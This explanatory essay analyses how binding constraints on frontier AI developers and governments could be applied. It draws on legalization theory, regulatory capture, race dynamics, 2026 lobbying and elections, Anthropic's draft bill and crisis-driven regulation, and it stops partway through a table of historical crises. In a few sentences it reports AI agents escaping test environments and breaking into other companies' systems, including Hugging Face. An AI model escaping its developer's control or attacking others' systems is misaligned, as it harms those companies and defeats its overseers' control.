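# Where Constraints on AI Developers and Governments Can Realistically Be Applied

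## What does it mean to constrain AI, and who would have to give something up?

AI governance is the set of laws, treaties, company policies and technical controls that people use to try to steer how others build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it now concerns foundation models (large general-purpose models that many products run on) and the few companies that train the most capable ones. People in the field call these companies frontier developers, and the best known include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

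AI has plenty of governance on paper. Simon Chesterman, a legal scholar writing in Just Security, traced a wave of guides and principles that began around 2016 among western technology companies and soon spread to governments. In 2021 all of UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI. Meanwhile, companies kept releasing more powerful systems, faster, and sidelined safety staff to get them to market. Official enthusiasm for limits has also faded. In 2023 OpenAI argued publicly for licensing powerful models, and governments held a summit on AI safety. According to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, the US federal government has since opposed the states' attempts to regulate frontier models, and the international summits have turned to investment and adoption.

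A constraint is a rule or physical limit that removes an option a company or government would otherwise have. Whoever is constrained gives up some freedom to decide later. If nobody gives anything up, the text is a statement of intent. Some laws are hard to classify by this standard. CSIS found that the American state bills that passed were the modest ones, which mirror what the industry already does. Such a law requires almost no change from a careful company when it takes effect, but it removes the option to stop being careful when a competitor pulls ahead, which may be very valuable.

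### From a pledge to a power to forbid

Limits on AI companies come in roughly four strengths, and the weakest is a pledge. In November 2026, six governments, including Canada and France, and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. According to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing of their models, to give early warnings and to shut systems down when things go wrong. It is unclear how anyone would enforce these commitments, and for now a signatory that goes back on them mainly risks its reputation.

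A duty to disclose goes further. California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2025, requires large frontier developers to write, implement and publish a safety framework, according to the bill digest at CalMatters. The public learns how a company plans to handle catastrophic risk, though the company keeps much of the freedom to decide what that plan is.

An enforceable duty requires certain conduct by law and carries a penalty for violations. The California law only partly does this, because developers write the frameworks they must follow. An analysis for the California Legislature lists fines of up to $1 million per violation for a developer that fails to comply with its own framework. In the European Union's AI Act, legislators chose the duties. Developers of the most capable models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report incidents, and protect the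 models against intrusion.

The strongest constraint is an authority's power to forbid. *Article 93* of the AI Act, as published by the European Commission, allows the Commission to request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue", and if the company offers to mitigate the risk, it can make that offer binding. The US federal government acted more bluntly in June 2026, when it issued an export control directive barring non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Newsday (2026) reported that Anthropic took both offline to comply, although it did not think the government's security concern warranted the step.

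In November 2026, a panel that Newsom convened recommended that California let state officials order an emergency shutdown when a developer refuses to contain a dangerous system, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could then ask a court to suspend it. The state has no such authority today, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, and would need new legislation to get it.

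A company under a duty knows the rule in advance and works out how to meet it, whereas a power to forbid lets an official decide case by case, sometimes overnight. That discretion makes the power useful in an emergency but also open to abuse.

### Obligation, precision and delegation

The scale from pledge to prohibition is rough, since two binding rules can bind to very different degrees. *The Concept of Legalization* (Abbott, Keohane and colleagues, 2000) offers a finer measure that splits a rule's legal character into three parts.

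Obligation is the extent to which a rule legally binds the parties, so that others can judge their conduct against the law and seek a remedy for a breach. Precision is how clearly the rule specifies what they must do or avoid. Delegation is how much authority the parties have handed to a third party, such as a court or an agency, to interpret the rule, apply it, settle disputes and perhaps make further rules. Each is a matter of degree and can vary without the others. Reducing each to high or low gives eight combinations, and Abbott and colleagues found real examples of all of them, including these six:

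| Instrument | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Trade Organization agreement on intellectual property | High | High | High |
| Competition rules of the original European Economic Community | High | Low | High |
| Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer (1987) | High | High | Low |
| Vienna Convention on the ozone layer (1985) | High | Low | Low |
| Helsinki Final Act on European security (1975) | Low | High | Low |
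| Group of Seven (G7) | Low | Low | Low |

Vague rules with a strong interpreter, the combination in the second row, are stronger than they look. The Treaty of Rome broadly prohibited agreements that distort competition, and European courts and officials gradually turned that prohibition into a detailed body of law. Abbott and colleagues regard this combination as a common and effective way to deal with uncertainty. The EU has tried something similar with its AI Act. CSIS describes the Act's duties on frontier developers as broadly worded, with the detail left to a voluntary code of practice. Whether those duties become as precise as competition law will depend heavily on how their interpreters use their authority.

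Where no one has strong authority to interpret vague rules, as in most international relations, the parties mostly interpret them for themselves. A treaty can also be strongly binding and still let parties withdraw. Most arms control agreements repeat a clause from the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water. The clause lets a party withdraw if it decides for itself that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

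None of the three measures shows how demanding a rule is. A non-binding declaration can have the same content as a treaty. A precise rule can also demand less than a vague one, as Abbott and colleagues illustrate with a road sign. If drivers normally go 50 miles per hour and take "drive slowly" to mean 10 below their usual speed, that sign will slow them to 40, but a speed limit of 55 won't slow them at all.

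Harder law is not always better. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, argued that softer forms have advantages of their own and that states and firms often prefer them. Softer forms can also come first. The ozone rules began in 1985 with a convention that was binding but mostly urged states to act, and precise limits followed two years later.

### Four places to apply a limit

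Most law regulates how people use a product, not the product itself. That may often be enough for AI; Chesterman thinks most laws can govern most uses of AI most of the time. Sastry and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that regulating use fails for the most severe risks. Running one copy of a model takes little computing power, so authorities would struggle to find every copy. Thieves or hostile states can also steal a model that its developer never released. The harm can spread far beyond where someone ran the model, for instance if it helped design a pathogen and the design then circulated. Sastry and colleagues conclude that governments must also regulate how companies develop models that pose these risks.

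That leaves four layers, meaning places where a limit can take effect, regardless of who wrote it. The June directive, for example, came from Washington but took effect at a developer.

Executives and engineers at model developers control what the company trains, how it tests the result and when it releases it. Illinois now constrains that control by requiring outside evaluation of frontier models. The developer gives up some secrecy and the right to be the only judge of its own work.

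Infrastructure means the chips, cloud services and data centres that developers depend on. A handful of suppliers control it. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that Taiwan's TSMC made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips and relied on lithography machines from a single manufacturer, ASML. They also reported that Nvidia held over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics processors. The best-known constraint is US export controls, which restrict China's access to high-performance chips. Under these controls, chipmakers lose sales and Chinese buyers lose computing power.

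National governments write the law for everyone else, and they also command armies, police forces and intelligence services that want to use AI themselves. A rule on which AI systems the state may buy or operate would constrain governments themselves, and officials would have to give something up.

There is no authority above states, so control over international agreements stays with the states that negotiate them. In 2021, Chesterman proposed an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries with civilian nuclear programmes are not building weapons. States would agree to prohibit certain things, with weaponised AI and AI that nobody can contain as the obvious candidates, and would accept reliable enforcement. Each state would give up a military option and some of its secrecy. Chesterman also sees a practical obstacle in that private companies dominate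 AI, but international organisations are badly suited to letting them participate.

### Limits on companies and limits on governments

A legislature gives up little of its own freedom when it restricts AI companies, but restricting the state's use of AI takes options away from ministers, generals and police chiefs. The EU's AI Act covers more models and risks than any American state law, yet according to the European Commission's *Scope and objectives*, it exempts systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation is involved. A legal commentary on Verfassungsblog reports that negotiators settled that exception in the final stages of their talks.

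Governments sometimes constrain themselves, often in small ways. The Governor of California (2026), in a March order on buying AI, gave officials 120 days to recommend reforms to the rules on which contractors state bodies may hire, including powers to suspend firms or declare them ineligible. Such reforms would limit the state only as a customer, and a later governor could revoke the order.

A firmer limit needs someone outside the executive to enforce it. The European Convention on Human Rights lets states restrict certain rights for national security, but Abbott and colleagues point out that a court supervises the exception. Under the test-ban clause, each state judges its own case. A security exception can therefore leave a limit on government effective, but that depends heavily on who rules on the exception.

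### Three claims and five tests

Many people predict that nobody will seriously limit AI until something terrible happens. Chesterman presents the choice as either rethinking the incentives of companies and states or waiting for a crisis. The prediction combines three claims, any of which could be false even if the other two are true.

One claim is that those who hold power over AI resist limits on it. Chesterman calls it the tragedy of AI governance that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, while those with the most interest have the least leverage. In *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), he adds that AI is shifting economic and political power from governments to companies. The claim is specifically about binding limits. OpenAI's earlier support for licensing and the September 2026 call for a slowdown by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, do not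 refute it, but both are reasons to ask exactly what companies resist.

Another claim is that crises weaken resistance to constraints. In 2024, Governor Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required developers to build in a "kill switch". Two years later, after AI agents broke out of test environments and attacked other companies, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require one, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). This single case fits the claim but doesn't establish it, especially since Newsom is a likely presidential contender and the public is alarmed.

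The remaining claim is that some layers are easier to constrain than others. If so, people who want limits on AI can make progress between crises by focusing on the easier layers.

Sastry and colleagues give four reasons why computing power is a promising target: authorities can detect it, deny people access to it, and measure it, and it comes from only a few suppliers. The first three tests below extend that reasoning to all four layers. The other two concern whether a limit can be adopted and whether it will last.

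1. Are there few actors? A regulator can inspect, bargain with or fine ten companies, and cannot do the same with ten million users.
2. Can anyone observe compliance? Inspectors can count chips far more easily than they can trace an algorithm, and a rule whose breach nobody can see restrains mainly the honest.
3. Is the constrained thing hard to replace? If a company can switch to another supplier, method or country, the limit only moves the activity elsewhere.
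4. Do the costs fall on someone other than the rule-maker? People give up other people's options more readily than their own.
5. Is the constraint hard to undo? Even a binding law can soften: the EU postponed its duties for high-risk AI systems in an amendment that took effect in July 2026, the text of which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

A limit that passes the fifth test is hard to undo, which also makes it hard to correct. Half a century ago, David Collingridge observed that a new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody knows enough about its harms to justify slowing it down, and that control has become expensive and slow by the time the harms are plain. He advised keeping decisions about technology flexible or reversible. Legislators who are unsure what they are regulating therefore have some reason to hesitate before they pass a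 limit that is hard to undo.

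## Why do companies and governments resist binding limits?

Legislators may be right to hesitate when they don't yet understand what they are regulating. But many limits fail even when their benefits are fairly clear, and economists and political scientists have been trying to explain why since the 1960s. They mostly studied older industries such as oil, trucking and banking, but much of their reasoning also applies to AI.

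### A few lose a lot and many gain a little

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) argues that people who share an interest will not necessarily work together to advance it. Suppose a law would be worth $10 to each of a million people and would cost five companies $1 million each. Its total benefit would be twice its cost. But someone who spends a weekend campaigning for it gets the same $10 as someone who stays at home, so almost no one campaigns. Each company, however, has enough at stake to hire a lobbyist whatever the other four do.

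Olson thought that self-interested people would act for their group only if it was small or if something, such as coercion, pushed them to. Elinor Ostrom, who studied groups that cooperate, notes that this idea soon became known as the "zero contribution thesis". The political scientist Melnick describes what it implies for clean air: each citizen gains only a little from environmental rules, while relatively few companies bear most of the cost, so we would expect the law to neglect the citizens. Yet the United States has passed many environmental rules over industry's objections.

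James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, had an explanation for cases like that. According to Contemporary Thinkers' *The Politics of Regulation*, he sent students to study regulatory agencies in the late 1970s to test the theory that industries control their regulators, a theory he thought misguided. The resulting book covered nine regulatory programmes. DeLong, in *Models of Regulation*, found it a bit shapeless but saw some useful synthesis in Wilson's own chapters. People still use Wilson's way of sorting policies by whom they burden and whom they benefit. The examples here come from Stanford University's *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples*.

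| | A few people gain | Many people gain |
|---|---|---|
| **A few people pay** | Interest-group politics (telecommunications) | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) |
| **Many people pay** | Client politics (river and harbour projects) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

A safety rule for frontier developers fits what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because a handful of companies bear the burden and everyone gets a lower chance of disaster. Wilson thought such policies could pass only when a skilled advocate roused a usually inattentive public, often with the help of a scandal or crisis. His theory gives some support to the prediction that limits on AI will follow a disaster.

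Pre-emption, in which a federal law displaces state laws, looks more like client politics. Developers gain a single set of rules, while the loss of state protections is spread thinly across everyone else. Data centres are different because much of the burden falls on people who live nearby. By Election Day in November 2026, 43 cities had voted to restrict data centre development, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*.

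### Rules that an industry wants

Companies sometimes want regulation. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries usually acquire regulation for themselves and that it operates mainly for their benefit. The state can coerce people, which no company can legally do, and Stigler listed four things an industry might want from that power: cash subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that hold back substitute products, and fixed prices.

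Cash is often the least attractive of these, because it draws in new firms that want a share. By Stigler's figures, quotas on imported oil cost Americans $5 billion a year or more. The industry would have been just as happy with $2.5 billion in cash, except that refiners would have had to split it with every newcomer, so they preferred the quotas. Stigler also noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. In Texas and Louisiana, a truck that competed with the railways by serving two or more stations could carry only half the load of a truck that served one.

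People now call this regulatory capture, though Stigler never used the phrase in the article. He built on Olson's reasoning that a small group of producers organises better than a mass of consumers (ProMarket, 2021). Capture doesn't require bribes. Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* that it often works through expertise that regulators lack, staff who move between industry and government, and influence over what reaches the agenda.

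Stigler overstated his case. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that within a few years of his article the US government deregulated airlines and trucking, removing the barriers he had described, while new consumer and environmental rules took effect despite industry opposition. His trucking data can also be explained without industry influence, since the sparsely populated states that have longer rail routes also have emptier roads, and so could safely allow heavier trucks. Stigler also assumed, without showing it, that a rule that helps an industry must hurt the public.

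Sam Peltzman, an economist who developed Stigler's theory, later proposed a softer version that seems to fit AI better. According to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), he observed that even rules with real safety benefits can favour large firms. For example, an established company can afford the high cost of proving that a drug is safe and effective far more easily than a small one can. The banking reforms after the 2008 financial crisis likewise drove many smaller banks out of business.

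An AI company with billions in revenue can easily afford a $5 million audit, but a start-up with twenty employees might not survive the expense. Legislators can avoid much of this problem by exempting small developers, as California does by applying its law only to large ones. The exemption doesn't help a company that is about to outgrow it, and the leading AI companies may fear that competitor most.

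### Issues that voters ignore

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper compared how several European countries and Japan regulate corporate takeovers. Managers usually got the rules they wanted as long as few voters cared. Legislators left the details to experts, most of whom worked for companies or relied on them for information. Once an issue became prominent, politicians had to compete for voters' approval, and expertise and access mattered much less.

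If Culpepper is right, spending on lobbyists matters less than how many voters are paying attention. It is hard to say whether AI gets enough attention for voters to outweigh lobbyists. Many voters care about AI in general, but few people will ever have an opinion on who should choose a company's safety evaluator. Clauses like that decide how tightly a law binds, and they are about as obscure as takeover rules.

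### A race between two companies

So far the companies have been on the same side, but they also compete with one another, which gives each of them a separate reason to refuse limits. Suppose two developers must each decide whether to pause work on a dangerous kind of model or race ahead. Company A's payoff comes first in each cell:

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
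| **A races** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B pauses, A gets 3 by pausing and 5 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by pausing and 1 by racing. So A does better by racing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both race and get 1 each, though they would have gotten 3 each if both had paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If a government penalises racing, A does better by pausing against a rival that races once the penalty exceeds 1, because the payoff from racing then falls below the 0 it gets from pausing. Against a rival that pauses, the penalty must exceed 2 to bring the payoff from racing below the 3 that A gets from pausing. Pausing is therefore each company's best choice, whatever the other does, only when the penalty is above 2. A penalty of 1.5 would leave one company racing alone for a payoff of 3.5 while the other paused, which is perhaps a worse result than it sounds,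 since the company that obeyed gets nothing.

Companies also weigh a penalty by their chance of being caught. If the government catches only half of those who race, the penalty must exceed 4 to have the same effect. California's fines of up to $1 million per violation look small by this standard. Anthropic spent about $2 million on federal lobbying between July and September 2026.

A company in this position can sincerely want a rule that binds everyone and still refuse to stop on its own. Dario Amodei's call for the whole industry to slow down is consistent with that. The companies can't easily agree among themselves to hold back either, because such agreements between competitors may break competition law. *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (Infobae, 2026) reports that OpenAI lobbied in the third quarter of 2026 for antitrust protection when competitors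 share information.

The result depends on each company valuing racing alone at 5. A company that truly feared its own systems might value it at less than the 3 it gets if both pause, because winning the race wouldn't protect it from the disaster. It would then pause if it trusted its rival to pause, and the two would need reliable information about each other more than they would need a fine. So part of the disagreement about whether companies can restrain themselves is about how dangerous their executives believe the technology is.

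### Why governments hold back

Chesterman's essay in Just Security extends the problem from companies to governments and names three obstacles: power over AI has moved into private hands, most states fear that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere, and the world is bad at solving problems that require collective action, such as climate change. The second obstacle works like the race described above, but between countries, with no higher authority to impose the penalty. Chesterman thinks it is rational for small countries to wait for larger ones to set the rules.

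Because of the first obstacle, governments lack knowledge as well as leverage. In 2022, companies released all but three of the dozens of significant machine learning models that Stanford tracks. In 2021, the US government allocated $1.5 billion to academic AI research outside defence, about what Google spent on DeepMind alone. Many of the people who can tell officials whether a proposed rule is workable work for the companies it would bind.

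The physicist Steven Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, argues that even a determined government would struggle to keep limiting AI development. Unlike giving up nuclear weapons, it would mean forgoing better diagnostics, faster drug discovery and higher farm yields. Objectors would include oncologists, farmers and teachers as well as technology executives. Koonin thinks the burden would fall on many people, which makes such a limit a matter of majoritarian politics in Wilson's terms. He adds that Americans who are angry about AI mostly object to how people use it and how much energy it consumes, and that few of them want their country to leave the frontier.

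The Trump administration has been reluctant even to write rules it could later make binding. Koonin reports that in June 2026 it issued an order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to share models with federal evaluators, with an explicit provision that the order does not authorize mandatory licensing. The president had already withdrawn a more ambitious draft.

### When waiting is the better choice

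Not all resistance comes from self-interest or rivalry. People will know more later, so the freedom to wait is worth something.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI proves dangerous. A rule that takes effect now gains 100 if AI is dangerous and loses 15 if it is safe, so its expected value is 0.2 × 100 − 0.8 × 15 = 8. If the government waits, it loses nothing if AI is safe, and it can still gain 50 if AI is dangerous and a warning arrives in time. If p is the chance that the warning arrives in time, waiting has an expected value of 0.2 × 50 × p = 10p, so it is better than the rule only if p exceeds 0.8.

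That argument for binding now depends heavily on the estimated chance of danger. If the chance of danger is 15%, the rule is worth only 2.25, and waiting is better once the chance of a timely warning exceeds 30%. If the chance of danger is below about 13%, the rule is worse than doing nothing. Two people who agree on everything else could still disagree about whether to bind because one puts the danger at 20% and the other at 12%.

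Relying on "a timely warning" also requires the large assumption that the government would act on it. Everything that makes limits hard to pass today would still apply then, and the industry would probably be larger, with more people depending on its products. The relevant probability is the chance of a warning multiplied by the chance of a response, and that product is unlikely to exceed 0.8.

The case for waiting is stronger if early rules lock in mistakes. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed mandates for a new technology can fix early assumptions in law. They also warn that companies may move elsewhere or design around the rules in ways that keep the risk but make it harder to see. Koonin doubts that the most obvious rule, a formal safety test before release, would work at all, because the risks are so broad and the technology changes so quickly.

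Part of the disagreement is about how to write the rule. If a regulator can correct mistakes quickly, the loss from binding unnecessarily might fall from 15 to 5. The rule is then worth 16, while waiting is worth at most 10, even if a warning is certain to come. But a regulator who can correct a rule can also weaken it under pressure. Legislators have to judge whether future officials are more likely to fix the rule or weaken it, and Olson's and Stigler's theories give little reason for optimism.

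### Lobbying and elections in 2025 and 2026

If AI companies expect binding limits to hurt them, they should spend more on politics as such limits become more likely. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61% more than a year earlier. They have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

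Those totals need some care, because the companies' own filings add up to only $5.79 million: $2.15 million for Nvidia, $2.11 million for Anthropic and $1.53 million for OpenAI. Infobae attributes the gap to Nvidia's use of a different legal definition of lobbying from the other two. Older technology companies still spend more. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reported that Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter. Google and Microsoft spent about $6.5 million and $5 million in the first half of the year, roughly their usual amounts, according to Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. The new money comes mainly from companies that previously had only a small presence in Washington.

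A company's lobbying spending also doesn't show what it asked for. POGO notes that some companies favour more oversight, although one campaigner told it that all the money was on the side of no regulation. The elections show the division more clearly.

Two networks of super PACs, American campaign groups that can raise and spend unlimited sums, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with money from technology investors and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted light federal regulation. Public First wanted stricter rules, and its donors included Amodei, who gave $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to a nonprofit associated with Public First, on the condition that it not spend the money on elections.

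| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred policy | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Congressional candidates backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected, in NDTV Profit's count | 41 | 10 |

The win rates are a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future gave much of its money to candidates in safe seats. The most important contest was a June primary in New York, where it helped defeat Alex Bores, the architect of the state's AI law. According to NDTV Profit, Leading the Future spent $8 million on that race, and Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores.

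Winning that race seems to have hurt Leading the Future a good deal. OpenAI employees objected so strongly that Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation. Meta, which ran its own midterm campaign on AI, took back $25 million of the $65 million it had put in. Sledge found that by late October only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Byron Donalds, a Republican who won the governorship of Florida with more than $2 million in help from Leading the Future, endorsed state regulation that the group's donors opposed.

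Money and access became somewhat less useful once voters cared about the issue, roughly as Culpepper would have expected. The poll is also some evidence against Koonin's view that the public will not support restraint for long, although voters who fear AI may still resent losing a particular product.

The side that claimed to speak for the general public outspent its opponents, but much of its money came from wealthy people in and around the AI industry who want stricter rules, not from the public. The spending therefore fits Olson's theory better than it first appears to. Wansley (2015) had recommended a similar strategy of finding private interests to fight for a useful rule when other powerful private interests oppose it. The drawback is that supporters of regulation then depend on allies who have their own businesses to protect.

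Opponents of regulation also have an advantage regardless of who wins elections. A federal law must pass the House and the Senate and survive a possible veto, and opponents can stop it at any one of these stages. Leading the Future's spokesman pointed out after the election that AI regulation cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In October 2026 Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had been circulating to a few congressional offices. Anthropic had spent years asking for regulation. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which summarizes its proposals, called for independent evaluation of models and for government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments. In June Anthropic had written that without a strong federal law, states should keep full authority to legislate.

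Under Anthropic's draft bill, independent evaluators would periodically assess each developer and its frontier models. An evaluator who found an imminent risk would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but no other federal agency could suspend it. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control, and involve more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that this definition leaves out other harms, such as fraud.

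Critics mostly compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the House had introduced in July. Shakeel Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, listed several ways in which Anthropic's version was weaker:

- Evaluators would need no licence and could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding audit.
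- The court would owe no deference to the Commerce Department or to the evaluators. It would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, users and the public, but the draft doesn't tell it to consider the harm of leaving the model running.
- The draft would override the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois, and would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk.
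- The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model, so any tightening would need a new act of Congress.

Together, the last two are a version of the lock-in problem, except that the early mistake here would be too weak a rule. Hashim did say the draft had better provisions than FRONTIER on company security, models that escape containment, and AI that automates AI research.

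Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied within days, and Zvi Mowshowitz quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino described the draft as a translation of the June proposals and said it left out some things the company would like to see in law. He promised to revise the language on pre-emption, but added that some members of Congress won't vote for a bill unless it constrains regulation somewhere. He defended the role of the court, arguing that the power to halt a model is large and open to abuse. He said the harm threshold came straight from California law, though it was probably time to reconsider it.

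The threshold shows how early assumptions survive. Legislators settled on the threshold's numbers as a compromise before anyone had seen a serious incident. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic still copied the numbers into its draft, although Mowshowitz points out that such an incident would not meet the threshold.

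### Sincere concern, self-protection or a moat?

Some critics think that safety rules mainly protect the companies that already lead. Chesterman suspects that the largest developers ask for regulation at least partly to raise their competitors' costs. According to the commentary site AI Central, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson has called the developers' safety campaign a strategy to lock competitors out. AI Central makes the same charge about the voluntary accord that six companies signed at the White House in September. Each signatory already had the internal controls the accord describes, so if Congress wrote those controls into law, only newcomers would have to build them.

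That charge has a sound basis in Peltzman's work, but it fits Anthropic's draft poorly. The draft has cheap audits, no licensing of evaluators and no regulator able to add requirements, whereas a company that wanted to burden its rivals would ask for the opposite on each point.

Self-protection fits the draft better. Mowshowitz, in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, concluded that Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether the government can enforce them against everyone. The company had recent reasons to worry, since the Trump administration banned it from the Pentagon in February and forced it to take its most advanced models offline in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft pretty reasonable but weaker than FRONTIER, and said its main weaknesses are in emergency shutdowns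 and rulemaking. Those are also the powers a hostile president could most easily abuse, so someone who cared only about safety might want to limit them too.

There is also evidence of sincere concern. *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025) reported that in May 2025 Anthropic lobbied Congress against a bill to pre-empt state AI laws, which angered White House officials while most of the industry was courting them. It's hard to see what the company gained commercially. The leaked draft would even let a court halt a developer's internal use of a dangerous model, a provision that Mowshowitz, otherwise a harsh critic, called a big improvement.

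Anthropic probably wants both to limit the industry and to limit what this particular government can do to it. These aims conflict over who may shut down a model and on what evidence, and the draft mostly favors the second. If Anthropic's next version lets the Commerce Department set standards and license evaluators, that would be evidence against reading the draft as self-protection. A version that fixes only the wording on pre-emption would support that reading.

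## Do crises really produce binding constraints?

Stigler expected industries to get the rules they want. Many other scholars of regulation say instead that a disaster enrages the public, and politicians then pass a law that the industry has delayed for years. Carpenter and Sin (2007) wrote in *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* that this account was common but that hardly anyone had checked it against the historical record.

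The story implies that governments will not bind AI companies, or themselves, without a disaster, and that a disaster would get them to do it. Either claim could be true without the other, and anyone waiting for a crisis is relying on the second.

### How a crisis is supposed to work

In 1984 the political scientist John Kingdon published a book on how issues reach the US federal agenda. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains his model, in which three "streams" run largely independently of one another. The problem stream consists of the troubles that compete for officials' attention. The policy stream consists of the solutions that experts inside and outside government have worked out, often long before anyone asked for them. The political stream consists of the public mood, elections and pressure from interest groups.

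A big change becomes possible when someone connects all three during a policy window, a short period in which a reform that was politically impossible can pass. Kingdon called the people who do this policy entrepreneurs. Many of them already have a favourite solution and are waiting for a problem to attach it to. Most windows close before anyone succeeds, because attention moves to another problem. A disaster can supply the problem and perhaps change the public mood, but someone still needs a workable bill.

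Kingdon's model is hard to test. DeLeo and colleagues report that critics have faulted researchers for not defining or measuring its main concepts consistently. If a law passes, one can always say that the streams came together, and if it fails, one can say that a stream was missing.

*After Disaster* (Birkland, 1997) compares earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents as focusing events, meaning sudden, visible harms that move a problem onto the political agenda. In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in Alaska and spilled about 10 million gallons of crude oil. Outrage at the visible damage ended a fourteen-year deadlock in Congress over oil-spill legislation. The partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 did damage that nobody could see, in a field that was already polarised, and it led to less policy change.

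In a later article, *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (1998), Birkland added that interest groups mobilise after such events, some to widen the issue and others to contain it. An AI disaster would give safety campaigners a better opening, but it would also give AI companies more reason to spend money on lobbying.

Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones developed a theory to explain why policy in a field can barely move for decades and then change abruptly. In this theory, which Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006) summarise in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, Congress and the president can attend to only a few issues at a time, so they leave the rest to small communities of specialists, much as Culpepper found with takeover rules. When a single interest dominates such a community, Baumgartner and Jones call it a policy monopoly, and it depends on a reassuring public image. Outsiders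 mostly left nuclear power's specialists alone while Americans associated it with progress and expertise, but the monopoly began to collapse once opponents had linked it with danger and environmental damage.

After that, each change makes the next one easier. Baumgartner and Jones compare the process to dropping grains of sand on a pile, where one more grain can set off a landslide after a long build-up. Either a single major event or a series of minor ones can trigger reform. People may therefore give too much credit to the disaster that comes just before a law.

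The change can also come without a single disaster. Around 1968, press coverage of crime, public worry about it and congressional hearings on it rose together in the United States. Congress passed a major crime law that year, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Baumgartner and colleagues say it is impossible to tell which of the three was the main cause, because they reinforced one another.

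Laws from such a burst tend to last because the institutions they create stay in place after the public has lost interest. This helps people who want limits that are hard to undo, but it also preserves badly designed limits. Baumgartner and colleagues regard attention as necessary for major change but not sufficient, and note that politicians often weaken a reform when they come to decide on it.

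### Nine crises compared

People who write about AI policy often cite the events below. The information on their harms and outcomes comes mainly from AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) and a 2026 study by Chatham House, a foreign policy institute in London.

| Event | Harm | Constraint that followed | Delay | Who it bound | Text ready beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sulfanilamide poisonings, 1937 | More than 100 deaths | US drug law of 1938 | 8 months | Drug makers | Yes, a stalled bill |
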